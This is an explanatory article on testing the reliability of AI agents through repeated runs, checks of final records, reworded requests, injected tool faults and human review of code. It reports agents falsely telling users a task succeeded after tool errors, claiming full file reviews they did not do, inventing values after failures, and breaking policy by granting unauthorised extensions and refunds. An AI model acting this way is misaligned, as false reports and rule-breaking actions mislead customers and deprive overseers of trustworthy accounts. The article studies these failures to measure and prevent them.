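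Good error correction can make the formula almost irrelevant. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports completing a million-step task without a mistake. An agent with 99.99% reliable steps and no error correction would have had almost no chance of doing that. The method breaks the task into the smallest possible steps and corrects errors as it goes, so it suits tasks with clear, checkable steps much better than tasks where an early misunderstanding looks like progress.

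### How many runs to ask for

The right number of runs depends on how much harm a failure would do and who would catch it. A buyer can choose a tolerable failure rate, then look up how many runs without a failure would rule out a higher one. The tolerable rates in this table are examples, not standards.

| Job | Who catches a mistake | Tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
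| Drafting replies for a clerk to edit | The clerk, before sending | 1 in 5 | 14 |
| Sorting emails by department | A colleague, a little later | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| Paying small refunds without review | Perhaps nobody | 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Making large payments without review | Perhaps nobody | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

Each run should use a different request, drawn from those the agent will really get. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures, which is good advice for improving an agent because early changes tend to have large effects. But tasks taken from past failures are harder than ordinary work, so the agent's score on them won't match its everyday success rate.

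Suppose a shop pays 1,000 refunds a month, and each wrong one costs it $60. After 59 clean runs, the agent's failure rate could still be 5%, which would cost $3,000 a month. After 299 clean runs, it could still be 1%, or $600 a month. At 50 cents a run, the extra 240 runs cost $120, so they are worth doing. The shop should choose the number of runs in advance and count every failure. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 5% chance of passing a test of 59 clean runs, but if its developer repeats the test ten times, the chance of passing at least once is 39%. If the developer changes the agent after a failure, the count restarts at zero.

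Human review can replace a lot of testing. If a clerk catches nine in ten wrong refunds, then 59 clean runs plus the clerk limit wrong payments to about 0.5%. Showing that limit without the clerk would take about 600 clean runs. This only works if the clerk checks the order itself. A clerk who reads only the agent's summary sees a $60 refund for a customer who did spend $60, and wrongly approves the money for the lamp.

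For the rarest and most damaging failures, testing alone becomes impractical, because even after nearly 3,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be one in a thousand. It may be easier to limit the damage a failure can do. If the shop's software holds every payment for a day before sending it, a person has time to cancel a mistaken payment that could not have been reversed once sent.

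## Check the records the agent left, over repeated runs

The agent's closing message is a poor guide to which runs succeeded. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a blog post from August 2026, opens with a hotel guest who asks a support agent for a quiet room. The agent collects the booking reference, finds the reservation and says it has added the request. But the special requests field in the hotel's records is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

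The story is an illustration, and the post doesn't report how often this happened. ThinkingBox is Microsoft's software for catching such failures. It lets an agent work on simulated business systems, then grades the end state, meaning the records, files or accounts the agent left, regardless of what the agent says it did. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes the software and the benchmark built on it. The scores below come from the paper's November revision, which covers more models than the August post.

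### Grading the quiet-room request

The quiet-room test compares the records before and after the run:

| Record | Before the run | Required afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Booking, special requests | empty | a quiet room, away from elevators and ice machines |
| Support ticket | open | solved, with the resolution "modification-completed" |

The agent also has to tell the guest that the hotel can't guarantee a quiet room. No database field records whether it did, so a second model reads the final message and answers one yes-or-no question about it.

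A check for the shop's refund agent would work the same way. After the run there should be exactly one new refund, for $60, on the order for the broken headphones, and nothing else should have changed. A refund for the lamp fails this check even though the call was valid and the payment went through. The run also fails if the agent refunds the headphones twice, or issues the correct refund but also changes the customer's address without being asked.

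Comparing the agent's tool calls with a model answer can reject a successful run, even though it may seem simpler than checking the records. Microsoft gives an example of such a test, which expects the agent to fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, change the booking and update the ticket, in that order. The test would fail an agent that read the ticket first, skipped the profile because it didn't need it, or repeated a lookup after a temporary error. Li and colleagues print a run in which GPT-5.4 passed the quiet-room task but would have failed a test of the order. It searched the hotel's policies twice, asked the guest for the booking reference, made four lookups at once, and then changed the booking and closed the ticket.

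### A fresh copy for every run

If the first run adds the quiet-room request and the second run reuses the database, an agent that does nothing could pass the second run because the request is already there. ThinkingBox avoids this by starting new tool servers for every run and loading them with the same initial records. When the conversation ends, it collects the changes through a tool hidden from the agent, runs the checks and shuts the servers down. The expected records are also hidden from the agent.

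The guest is another model, GPT-5.4-mini, with a private note of facts such as the booking reference. Its instructions tell it to answer only what the agent asks, to copy names and numbers exactly, and to reply "I don't know" when the note contains no answer. It can send at most ten messages after the opening request. This setup can show whether the agent asks for missing information or makes it up.

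Simulated users make mistakes too. Li and colleagues audited 19,390 replies from simulated users, and a pair of AI judges flagged 6.3% for an unsupported or contradictory claim. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of a sample of these flags, so the true rate is probably closer to 3%. The judges flagged 24% of replies in conversations with GPT-5.2 but under 2% in those with Claude Opus 5, so some agents may have failed a few more runs than others because of the simulated users' mistakes.

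### What 20 runs of each task showed

The benchmark has 507 tasks, roughly 100 in each of five areas: online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, a bank's internal IT support, and IT and staff support at a consulting firm. Each model attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. For most models, a run contained about ten tool calls, three or four of which were meant to change something.

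The average chance that one run succeeds (pass@1) and the chance that 20 in a row succeed (pass^20) put the models in different orders:

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20, as published | Tasks passed every time | Passed sometimes | Never passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
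| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Task counts are a safer basis for comparison than the published pass^20 figures. The paper estimates pass^20 by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task that an agent passed 19 times out of 20 still adds about 0.36 of a success. Counting only tasks with 20 successes would give GPT-5.4 25.2%. Opus 5's 47.53% is 241 out of 507, so it seems to count only those tasks already.

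Opus 5 passed all 20 runs on 241 of the 507 tasks. If it had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would pass all 20 runs of a given task only about 0.03% of the time (0.665²⁰), and probably wouldn't do so on any of the 507. Its failures are concentrated in particular tasks, including 106 that it never completed. On the remaining 160 tasks, it succeeded in about 60% of runs.

Most of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 failed on every run are possible, because Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the 507 tasks at least once and so must have solved at least 75 of those 106. Opus 5 may have misread a rule the same way each time, or the rule may be unclear.

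Kimi-K3 shows the opposite pattern. It solved 476 tasks at least once, more than any other model, but solved only 68 reliably. Its retries look harmless only because the benchmark undoes the effects of each failed attempt, which a real business can't do. An agent that succeeds on its fourth try may already have refunded the wrong order, closed the ticket and emailed the customer.

The average can be misleading. GPT-5.4 scored seven points higher than GPT-6 Astra on pass@1, but Astra had 103 more tasks that it passed in every run.

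Success also varied by area. Opus 5 passed 81% of runs in retail and 50% in hotel bookings, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 passed 69% in retail and 8% in car insurance. A good demonstration in retail is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will do in insurance. Scores on short programming exercises were an even worse guide. Li and colleagues also ran eight of the models on HumanEval+, which asks for single Python functions. All eight scored between 90.7% and 95.2% on it, but between 19.3% and 66.5% on the business tasks.

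Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a later post, adds Claude Opus 5.5. It scored 0.66 points above Opus 5 on pass@1, and both models passed 241 tasks on every run. The post also divides the price of all the runs by the number of successes, and separately by the number of tasks a model passed every time. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, cost only about 18 cents per success. But it passed only 38 tasks every time, so it cost $24.36 for each of those, compared with $6.80 for GPT-5.4 and $7.45 for GPT-6 Astra. These are estimates from list prices, and they leave out the cost of cleaning up after failures.

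### How the runs failed

Li and colleagues sorted the failed runs into four categories and printed a real example of each. The shares are averages over 14 models:

| Category | Share of failures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool error or failed lookup, with no recovery | 79.9% | An access upgrade returns an error, and the agent reports that it worked |
| Wrong update | 10.3% | The agent grants a third payment extension to a customer allowed two |
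| Incomplete resolution | 7.0% | The agent marks a ticket as solved while the parcel is still missing |
| No change made | 2.9% | The agent reads out a ticket's status but doesn't put it on hold, as the policy requires |

In the first example, an employee named Daniel has read-only access to a bank's admin panel and asks for permission to edit it. The agent checks his job and his current access, finds that he qualifies, and requests the upgrade. The access system returns an error because Daniel already has access to the panel. The correct response is to remove the old permission, grant the new one and record the change in a ticket. The agent does none of this but tells him, "I've updated your access accordingly."

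In the payment extension case, the agent looked up the customer's history, which listed two extensions in the past 12 months, and then granted another. Every call succeeded, so someone monitoring the agent for errors would have seen nothing wrong.

The 79.9% needs some care because the sorting rules run in a fixed order, starting with tool errors. A run with a failed lookup that the agent never recovered from and a wrong refund therefore counts only as a tool failure. The category describes an error visible in the trace, which may not have caused the failure. Tool failures make up 96.4% of Opus 5's failures, perhaps partly because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes of other kinds. The split also varies by domain, and wrong updates account for about 30% of the failures in car insurance.

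### A finished-looking run

Companies that can't check the end state often rely on signals that are easier to collect. Li and colleagues tested three of them on 121,680 runs by 12 models, of which 79,853 had failed the check of the records. The signals become stricter from row to row:

| What the log shows | Share of failed runs that show it |
| --- | --- |
| The agent finished with a final message and no open question | 84.9% |
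| It also called a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool result also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

Two thirds of the failures would have satisfied all three signals. The table covers only failures, but even if all 41,827 successful runs also satisfied them, only 44% of the runs that looked finished would have been successes. The proportion would be higher for the strongest models, since several of the 12 were weak.

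In nearly all the failures (98.95%), the final database differed from the expected one. A field held the wrong value in 78% of them, the agent had made an extra change in 43%, and a required change was missing in 25%. These errors overlap because one run can go wrong in several ways. The extra changes are a strong reason to compare all the records, not just the one the customer asked about.

### When the agent says the job is done

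An agent can end a run cleanly by honestly saying that it couldn't help, so a clean finish isn't the same as a false report. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted false reports separately in 9,876 published runs of customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by eight families of models. In airline and retail, the agent claimed success at the end of a little under half of the failed runs. The share varied from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to conclude in its written reasoning, without checking, that the action must have worked.

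In telecom, the share was only 3%. The simulated customer there can check the state of things independently, which may discourage false claims or reveal failures sooner. But this is a single area with 15 false reports, and it differs from the others in more than one way.

Advani tested whether five models, given several sets of instructions, could read an agent's transcript and judge whether the agent had finished. Given one false success and one real one, the best setup rated the false one as more doubtful 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The judges tended to believe confident language, and the best setup was one in which the agent's closing message had been deleted. A simple classifier based on word counts scored 83%. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a current model might do better, but it would still be reading the agent's account of a refund instead of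 checking for the refund itself.

Some jobs, such as reviewing 40 files for security problems, leave the files the same whether the agent read all of them or ten. The evidence is in the trace, which lists what the agent opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared traces with final reports over 1,140 runs of five review jobs. Most of the models ran in their makers' own harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex. An agent got credit for a file if it had received at least one line found only in that file.

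Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading, either because it claimed a full review (52.8%) or because it didn't mention the gap (27.5%). The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

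Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding, partly because simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and would probably be lower for short ones, but they show that the problem persists in strong models and ordinary commercial products.

Some false reports may be easy to prevent. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply was marked as a failure. Adding one sentence to the prompt to name a failure state cut the rate about tenfold. But clear errors aren't always enough, since Daniel's agent received one and still reported success.

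### Training on the same check

Checking the records gives a pass or a fail, which is also what reinforcement learning needs. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and software makes the choices that led to success more likely. Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B this way in the same simulated environment, but on tasks from outside the benchmark.

The software ran each training task eight times and compared each run's score with the average of the eight. If five runs passed and three failed, the average was 0.625, so each pass counted as 0.375 above average and each failure as 0.625 below. If all eight runs had the same result, every score equalled the average and the model learned nothing from that task. The team therefore first ran the untrained model on the candidate tasks and kept 187 that it seemed likely to pass between 8% and 90% of the time.

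After 50 rounds of training, the model attempted the benchmark again:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pass@1 | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed every time | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

The model's gain from training is in repeatability, as Milletarì and Kundu described. The trained version beats GPT-6 Astra on pass@1, but the number of tasks it passes on every run is still less than half of Astra's. The cost per task passed on every run fell from $24.36 to about $8, not counting training, which used 24 graphics processors.

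In one benchmark task, a traveller wants to swap a suite for a cheaper room on a $1,450 booking, and the policy requires a manager's approval first. Before training, the model went ahead without approval in 15 of 20 runs, refunding money and telling the traveller that everything was done. After training, it left the booking and payments alone in all 20, though one run still failed because the agent had left a tag off a record. The verdict is the same for a missing tag as for an unapproved refund, so a company using this kind of check would want to separate harmless failures from expensive ones.

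The training tasks used the same software, style of simulated user and grading method as the benchmark. Microsoft hasn't measured whether the improvement carries over to unrelated settings. It also points out that such a reward covers only what the checks require. If a check ignores the agent's final message, training on it doesn't directly reward honest reporting.

### What a check of the records can miss

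Only 30 of the benchmark's 507 tasks include a question about what the agent told the user, and the verdict on the other 477 depends entirely on the records. As on the Berkeley leaderboard, an agent can therefore make the right change, tell the customer that the change failed and still pass. The customer might then ask for it again.

An agent can also leave correct records after following a bad process. According to Advani, Cao and colleagues found that 27% to 78% of successful runs on τ-bench broke a procedure, for example by skipping a required check. An agent that refunds an eligible customer without verifying their identity leaves the right end state this time. Adding a separate rule about the trace, such as "no refund before an identity check", fixes this and still leaves the agent free to do everything else in any order.

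The records are synthetic: companies supplied real support cases in confidence, and Li and colleagues rebuilt them with invented customers, employees and firms. They don't claim the tasks are a representative sample of office work. They also left out cases with more than one defensible outcome, which may be where a human employee's judgement matters most. Opus 5's 66.5% is therefore a score for comparing models, and a real insurer could see a much higher or lower rate.

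All the models ran in one harness with the same instructions. Nearly all of those reached through an online service also had a medium reasoning setting and a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply. This makes the comparison fairer, but any model might do better in a harness built for it, and a harness that verified each change before replying might prevent some of the false reports. Failures of the test system, such as a service error, also count against the model.

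The simulated users are unusually easy to deal with because they stick to one goal, answer patiently and repeat themselves when asked. Real customers sometimes give the wrong order number, change their minds halfway through or get angry after the second question. The 20 runs of each task exclude this behavior by design.

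## Change the wording, the tools and the faults

Repeating a refund under the conditions the agent's maker chose can't show whether the success depended on those conditions. For example, the customer's request may happen to use the same words as the tool's description, or the payment service may never have timed out during the demonstrations.

To find out, a tester keeps the task and the required end state the same and changes one thing at a time. For the shop's refund agent, the tests could look like this:

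| What the tester does | Example | A good result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewords the request | "headphones arrived broken, money back pls" | The same refund |
| Changes the tool's interface | `order_id` becomes `orderId`, and dates arrive in another format | The same refund |
| Makes a tool fail | The order lookup times out once | The same refund, or an honest report that it didn't go through |
| Asks how confident the agent is | A score from 0 to 100 after each run | Lower scores on the runs that failed |

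A reworded request has to ask for the same thing. "My headphones broke" is a bad paraphrase of "my headphones arrived broken", because the shop may owe the customer money only if the headphones arrived broken.

As in a comparison of harnesses, the unchanged version also needs to be rerun. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran agents twice on the same tasks with no faults, and the two runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

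### Twelve measures

The most thorough attempt to turn such tests into scores comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took four headings from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to measure more than average performance, and defined twelve measures under them:

| Dimension | Measure | Question |
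| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Do repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail? |
| | Choice of actions | Do the runs use the same mix of actions? |
| | Order of actions | Do they take them in the same order? |
| | Resources | Do cost, time and number of calls stay similar? |
| Robustness | Faults | Does accuracy hold up when tools fail? |
| | Environment | Does it hold up when field names and data formats change? |
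| | Prompt | Does it hold up when the request is reworded? |
| Predictability | Calibration | Do runs with 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time? |
| | Discrimination | Is confidence higher on successes than on failures? |
| | Brier score | How far is the stated confidence from the result, squared and averaged? |
| Safety | Compliance | In what share of tasks does the agent break no rule? |
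| | Harm severity | When it does break one, how bad is the result? |

For a task that an agent completes in a share *p* of its runs, the outcome measure is

```
outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²
```

Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures only whether the runs agree. Of the two agents described earlier that both average 60%, the one that always solves the same 60 tasks would score 1, and the one with a 60% chance on every task would score about 0.04. (An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. Four readers independently spotted the mistake.)

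The three robustness measures all use one ratio. For reworded requests it is

```
prompt robustness = accuracy on reworded requests / accuracy on the originals
```

with a maximum of 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that drops from 20% to 18%. The ratio therefore needs the accuracy next to it. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, the weakest agent solved 16.7% of its tasks and got a perfect score for handling faults. The cap at 1 also means that luck can lower the score but never raise it above 1, so even an agent that didn't care about wording would tend to score slightly below 1.

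The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety stays out of it, since an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The models answered 165 GAIA questions, which involve browsing the web and reading files, and handled 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers ran each task five times. They also had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the tools' inputs and outputs, and set a 20% chance of a fault on each call.

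Over about two years of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but the reliability score rose only a little. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than earlier models. Newer models broke fewer rules on the airline tasks, as judged by GPT-4o. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

The study has several limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues list themselves. It covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each, and only 26 airline tasks. The models ran at temperature 0 wherever that setting was available, which may make them look more consistent than they would be in a product. The tested models are also older than the strongest current ones. The group was unusually careful in cleaning its data, though. It dropped 24 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in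 them, and it blocked three ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including copies online.

### Rewording the request

The tracker's figures for the 15 agents show which kind of change did the most damage:

| Change | Lowest score | Median | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injected faults | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Changed tool interface | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reworded request | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

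Twelve of the agents scored at least 0.95 with injected faults, but only two did with reworded requests. Luck alone can't easily explain the difference, because it affects all three tests.

The interface changes were fairly mild. In one example, `flight_number` became `flightNumber`, a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and the whole response moved inside another layer of JSON. Real updates can be more disruptive, for example by moving information to a different tool, and the group acknowledges that its changes cover only part of what agents encounter in real use.

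The rewordings imitate real users, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. On GAIA they caused large drops for several models, while on τ-bench most of the strongest models were little affected. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few sensible tool calls available, so a slight misreading does little harm. A similar misreading can send a web-search agent in a completely different direction.

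Not every rewording was fair. One published example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions France and asks about Paris directly, which leaves the agent two fewer steps. That would make the task easier, so it can't explain a drop in accuracy, but it shows why a person should read the rewordings before trusting the score.

Requests can also be vague. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models on 19 office tasks ten times each, producing 1,140 traces. Some tasks were precise, such as scheduling a design review with Bob at a given time. Others were open, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." On a scale from 0 to 1, the consistency of tool-call arguments across runs was 0.72 for the precise tasks and 0.52 for the vague ones. The wording of the task mattered more than the choice of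 model. Someone who demonstrates an agent with a precise request has therefore chosen the easier case, perhaps without meaning to.

Across all tasks, the order of tool calls was fairly stable (0.87), while the arguments varied more (0.69). By contrast, the Princeton agents chose similar kinds of actions each time but often in a different order. Yagubyan's tasks were short, averaging about three calls even for the hard ones, which leaves little to reorder.

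When an agent's tool order was stable, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it wasn't. Variation in arguments had no clear relation to correctness. Yagubyan concludes that a company could record a normal run and flag any later run whose first two calls differ from it, because 60% of the divergences began in those calls.

This check takes little effort and is probably useful, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if it had called the required tools, so a run that skipped one failed automatically. The variation in arguments was harmless partly because the tasks tolerated it, as when searches for "Alice" and "alice" found the same person. The shop's order numbers, 10473 and 10437, also differ only as arguments, but they refer to different orders.

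### Asking the agent how sure it is

An agent would be much easier to use if it could flag its probable failures. The shop could pay the refunds the agent was confident about and send the rest to a clerk. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by asking each agent for a confidence score from 0 to 100 after every task.

Calibration and discrimination measure different things. Suppose an agent gets 70 of 100 refunds right and reports 70% confidence on every one. Its calibration is perfect, but a clerk can't tell from the confidence scores which refunds to check. Another agent reports 95% on the 70 correct refunds and 85% on the 30 wrong ones. It is overconfident, but the clerk can catch every mistake by checking the refunds reported below 90%.

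Calibration has improved noticeably in newer models, especially Claude. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the tracker solved 80.0% of its tasks but scored only 0.54 for discrimination, where random confidence scores would get 0.50. Even on the airline tasks, most agents' confidence did not help identify failures, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had a modest ability to do so.

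A shop that plans to sort refunds by confidence should first check some low-confidence and high-confidence refunds and count the mistakes in each group, because confidence that is well calibrated on average isn't enough for sorting.

### Errors that announce themselves

The Princeton agents dealt with injected faults almost perfectly. This is hard to reconcile with ThinkingBox, where most failed runs contained a tool error or failed lookup that the agent never recovered from. Li and colleagues report that this was true of 97.0% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs.

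Princeton's figure compares accuracy with and without faults, while ThinkingBox's counts what went wrong in failed runs. If agents met an error in 500 runs and recovered in 450, the other 50 could still make up nearly all the failures. The kinds of fault also differ, which probably matters more.

The appendix to the Princeton paper prints the code that creates the faults. It triggers a fault on 20% of calls, but the code then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The agent sees a fault only when all three retries fail, which happens in 10.5% of the triggered cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 2% of all calls. If the experiments used the code as printed, an agent making ten calls would see no faults in four runs out of five. Nine in ten of the faults that reached it would have been plain errors, such as a timeout or a message about too many requests,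 and trying again would usually have worked.

ThinkingBox's errors often persist across retries. Daniel's request to edit the bank's admin panel, for example, would have kept failing until the agent removed his old permission.

Kraishan's experiment is the best available test of whether the type of fault matters. It used 24 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard and six models, namely versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning. In each faulty trial, one tool call went wrong in one of four ways. Counting only trials in which the fault occurred, the results were:

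| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same end state as a clean run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Only the missing tool clearly made the end state worse. The agent noticed it as often as it noticed a timeout, but had to find another way to do the job. This fits both larger studies, because the agent could mostly get past Princeton's faults by trying again but needed a new plan for Daniel's error.

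The last row is more worrying for a shop. The tool returned a value of the right type with the wrong content, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. For example, an order lookup might return $84 for the $60 headphones. Agents let these faults pass in about 41% of trials, compared with 9% for explicit errors. The end states look fine because the fault changed only what the agent read, not the records. If the agent only told the customer the wrong price, comparing the records would not reveal the error.

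Kraishan tried adding a line to the instructions telling the agent to check each result. The two Claude models given this line noticed 59.6% of wrong values, compared with 60.6% without it. Models with extended reasoning noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than the versions without it, although they changed their next action more often. Both versions recovered about equally often.

These aren't the strongest current models, and better ones may notice more. The count also relied on what an agent wrote, so an agent that spotted a wrong number and silently ignored it would be recorded as missing it. But for now a shop shouldn't rely on the agent to catch a wrong value, which is another reason to build a price limit into the `refund` tool.

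### A refund that went through without a reply

A timeout may also be misleading, because the payment service can send the $60 and then lose its connection before it replies. The agent sees an error, tries again, and the customer gets $120. Princeton's fault test can't catch this, because its code never runs the tool when it sends the agent a fault.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, studied calls that fail partway ("non-atomic" means that a call can do something other than fully succeed or fully fail). They simulated four cases:

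- The action happens, but the reply never arrives.
- The action happens, but the records don't show it yet.
- Only part of the action happens. An invoice may exist without an amount, for example.
- Someone else has changed the record since the agent last read it.

The proposed remedy is a wrapper that checks before it retries. When the outcome of a call is unclear, the wrapper waits briefly and reads the records. If the change is there, it reports success. If the change is missing, it sends the call again. If the records are inconclusive, it waits and checks again. Each call also carries an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when the call is repeated. A payment service that supports such keys ignores a second request with the same key.

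The agents had two jobs. One was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. With faults at their most frequent, when 35% of calls timed out after being sent, the results over 25 runs were:

| Job | Measure | Retry at once | Check first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activate a customer | Job completed | 64% | 100% |
| | Duplicate actions | 72% | 20% |
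| Record an invoice | Job completed | 96% | 100% |
| | Duplicate actions | 76% | 20% |

In the invoice job, the agent that retried immediately nearly always finished with the required records, but it duplicated an action in three quarters of its runs. A test that checked only for the correct invoice would have passed it.

In a separate experiment on the customer job, Mansoor and colleagues tried checking without retrying. This version completed about 80% of the jobs, compared with 72% for checking and then retrying, and 58% for retrying blindly. Both versions that checked did better than blind retrying, and the gap between them was small.

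The setup exaggerates the benefit, though. The experiment tested only one small model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and instructed the comparison agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. It therefore shows how much harm blind retries can do, but not how often an agent would make them without those instructions. Somebody also has to write a check for every tool, and it has to be thorough, because one that only confirms that an invoice exists would accept an invoice without an amount.

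Anyone can run a simple version of this test. The tester lets the payment tool issue the refund, replaces its reply with a timeout, and counts the refunds.

### Whether capability brings reliability

Better models might make all these measures unnecessary, because an agent that solved every task would be perfectly consistent and could honestly claim complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect agent, but point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can behave very differently.

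Two agents in their tracker solved nearly the same share of their tasks (50.3% and 49.9%) but differed in ways a buyer would miss by looking only at accuracy. The first was better with reworded requests (0.96 against 0.87), while the second was more consistent from run to run (0.67 against 0.55).

But the same table also supports the objection. Ranking the 15 agents by accuracy and by overall reliability gives very similar orders, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 (1 would mean identical orders). This is partly because of how the scores are calculated. The predictability score depends on the Brier score, which gives an agent that always claims to be certain a score equal to its accuracy. Predictability also varies far more between agents than the other two dimensions, from 0.43 to 0.84. The claim that the measures are independent of accuracy is therefore too strong.

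The scale also partly explains the "small gains". Most agents score close to 1 for handling faults, so there is little room to improve. An agent that goes from always failing a task to solving it half the time has become more capable, but its outcome consistency has fallen from 1 to 0.

Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the objection much closer to perfect accuracy. It has 136 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture, and three close variants of each. The models answer in one turn with no tools, so it doesn't test tool use. Kelly and colleagues asked every version six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

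| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these are harder for models than most easy questions. People using pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original versions correctly.

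In the table, the models that do better on one try are also more reliable over 16 tries. Astra gets all 16 right much more often than its one-try score would predict. If its errors were spread evenly over all the questions, it would do so only about 70% of the time.

Still, a model can become more reliable without becoming able to answer many more questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 got at least one of 16 answers right on nearly every question at both low and high reasoning effort, but the share of questions it got right all 16 times rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at high effort.

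Testing close variants of a question exposed failures that repeating a single version would have missed. Among the 12 best models, most questions with any failure had failures in only one of their four versions. On one spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions together had 11 in 324, so a demonstration using any of them would almost certainly have looked flawless.

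## Compare test scores with work people accept

Tests that rerun a task, reword it or break its tools all depend on a program to check whether each run passed. That program can pass work that nobody would use or fail good work. Someone who knows the job has to review the work to learn how often each error happens.

### Eighteen requests in two open-source projects

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made this comparison for code in its *Research Update* of August 2025. It took 18 requests from two large open-source projects, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each, and 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, attempted the same requests in a basic harness without seeing the tests that the human authors had written for their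 solutions. METR then ran those tests on the model's code.

The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that the project could not merge any of them (add them to its official code) without substantial extra work.

| Problem | Among 11 that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
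| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 2 of 4 |

The tests mostly separated working logic from broken logic, but on everything else the passing submissions were about as bad as the failing ones. One task was to write a function that cuts text by the characters a reader sees, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The agent's version has a special branch for text with zero characters, but the line that counts characters always returns at least one, so the branch can never run. A test that compares outputs can't detect this, and a maintainer who merged the code would have to keep explaining the branch to other people.

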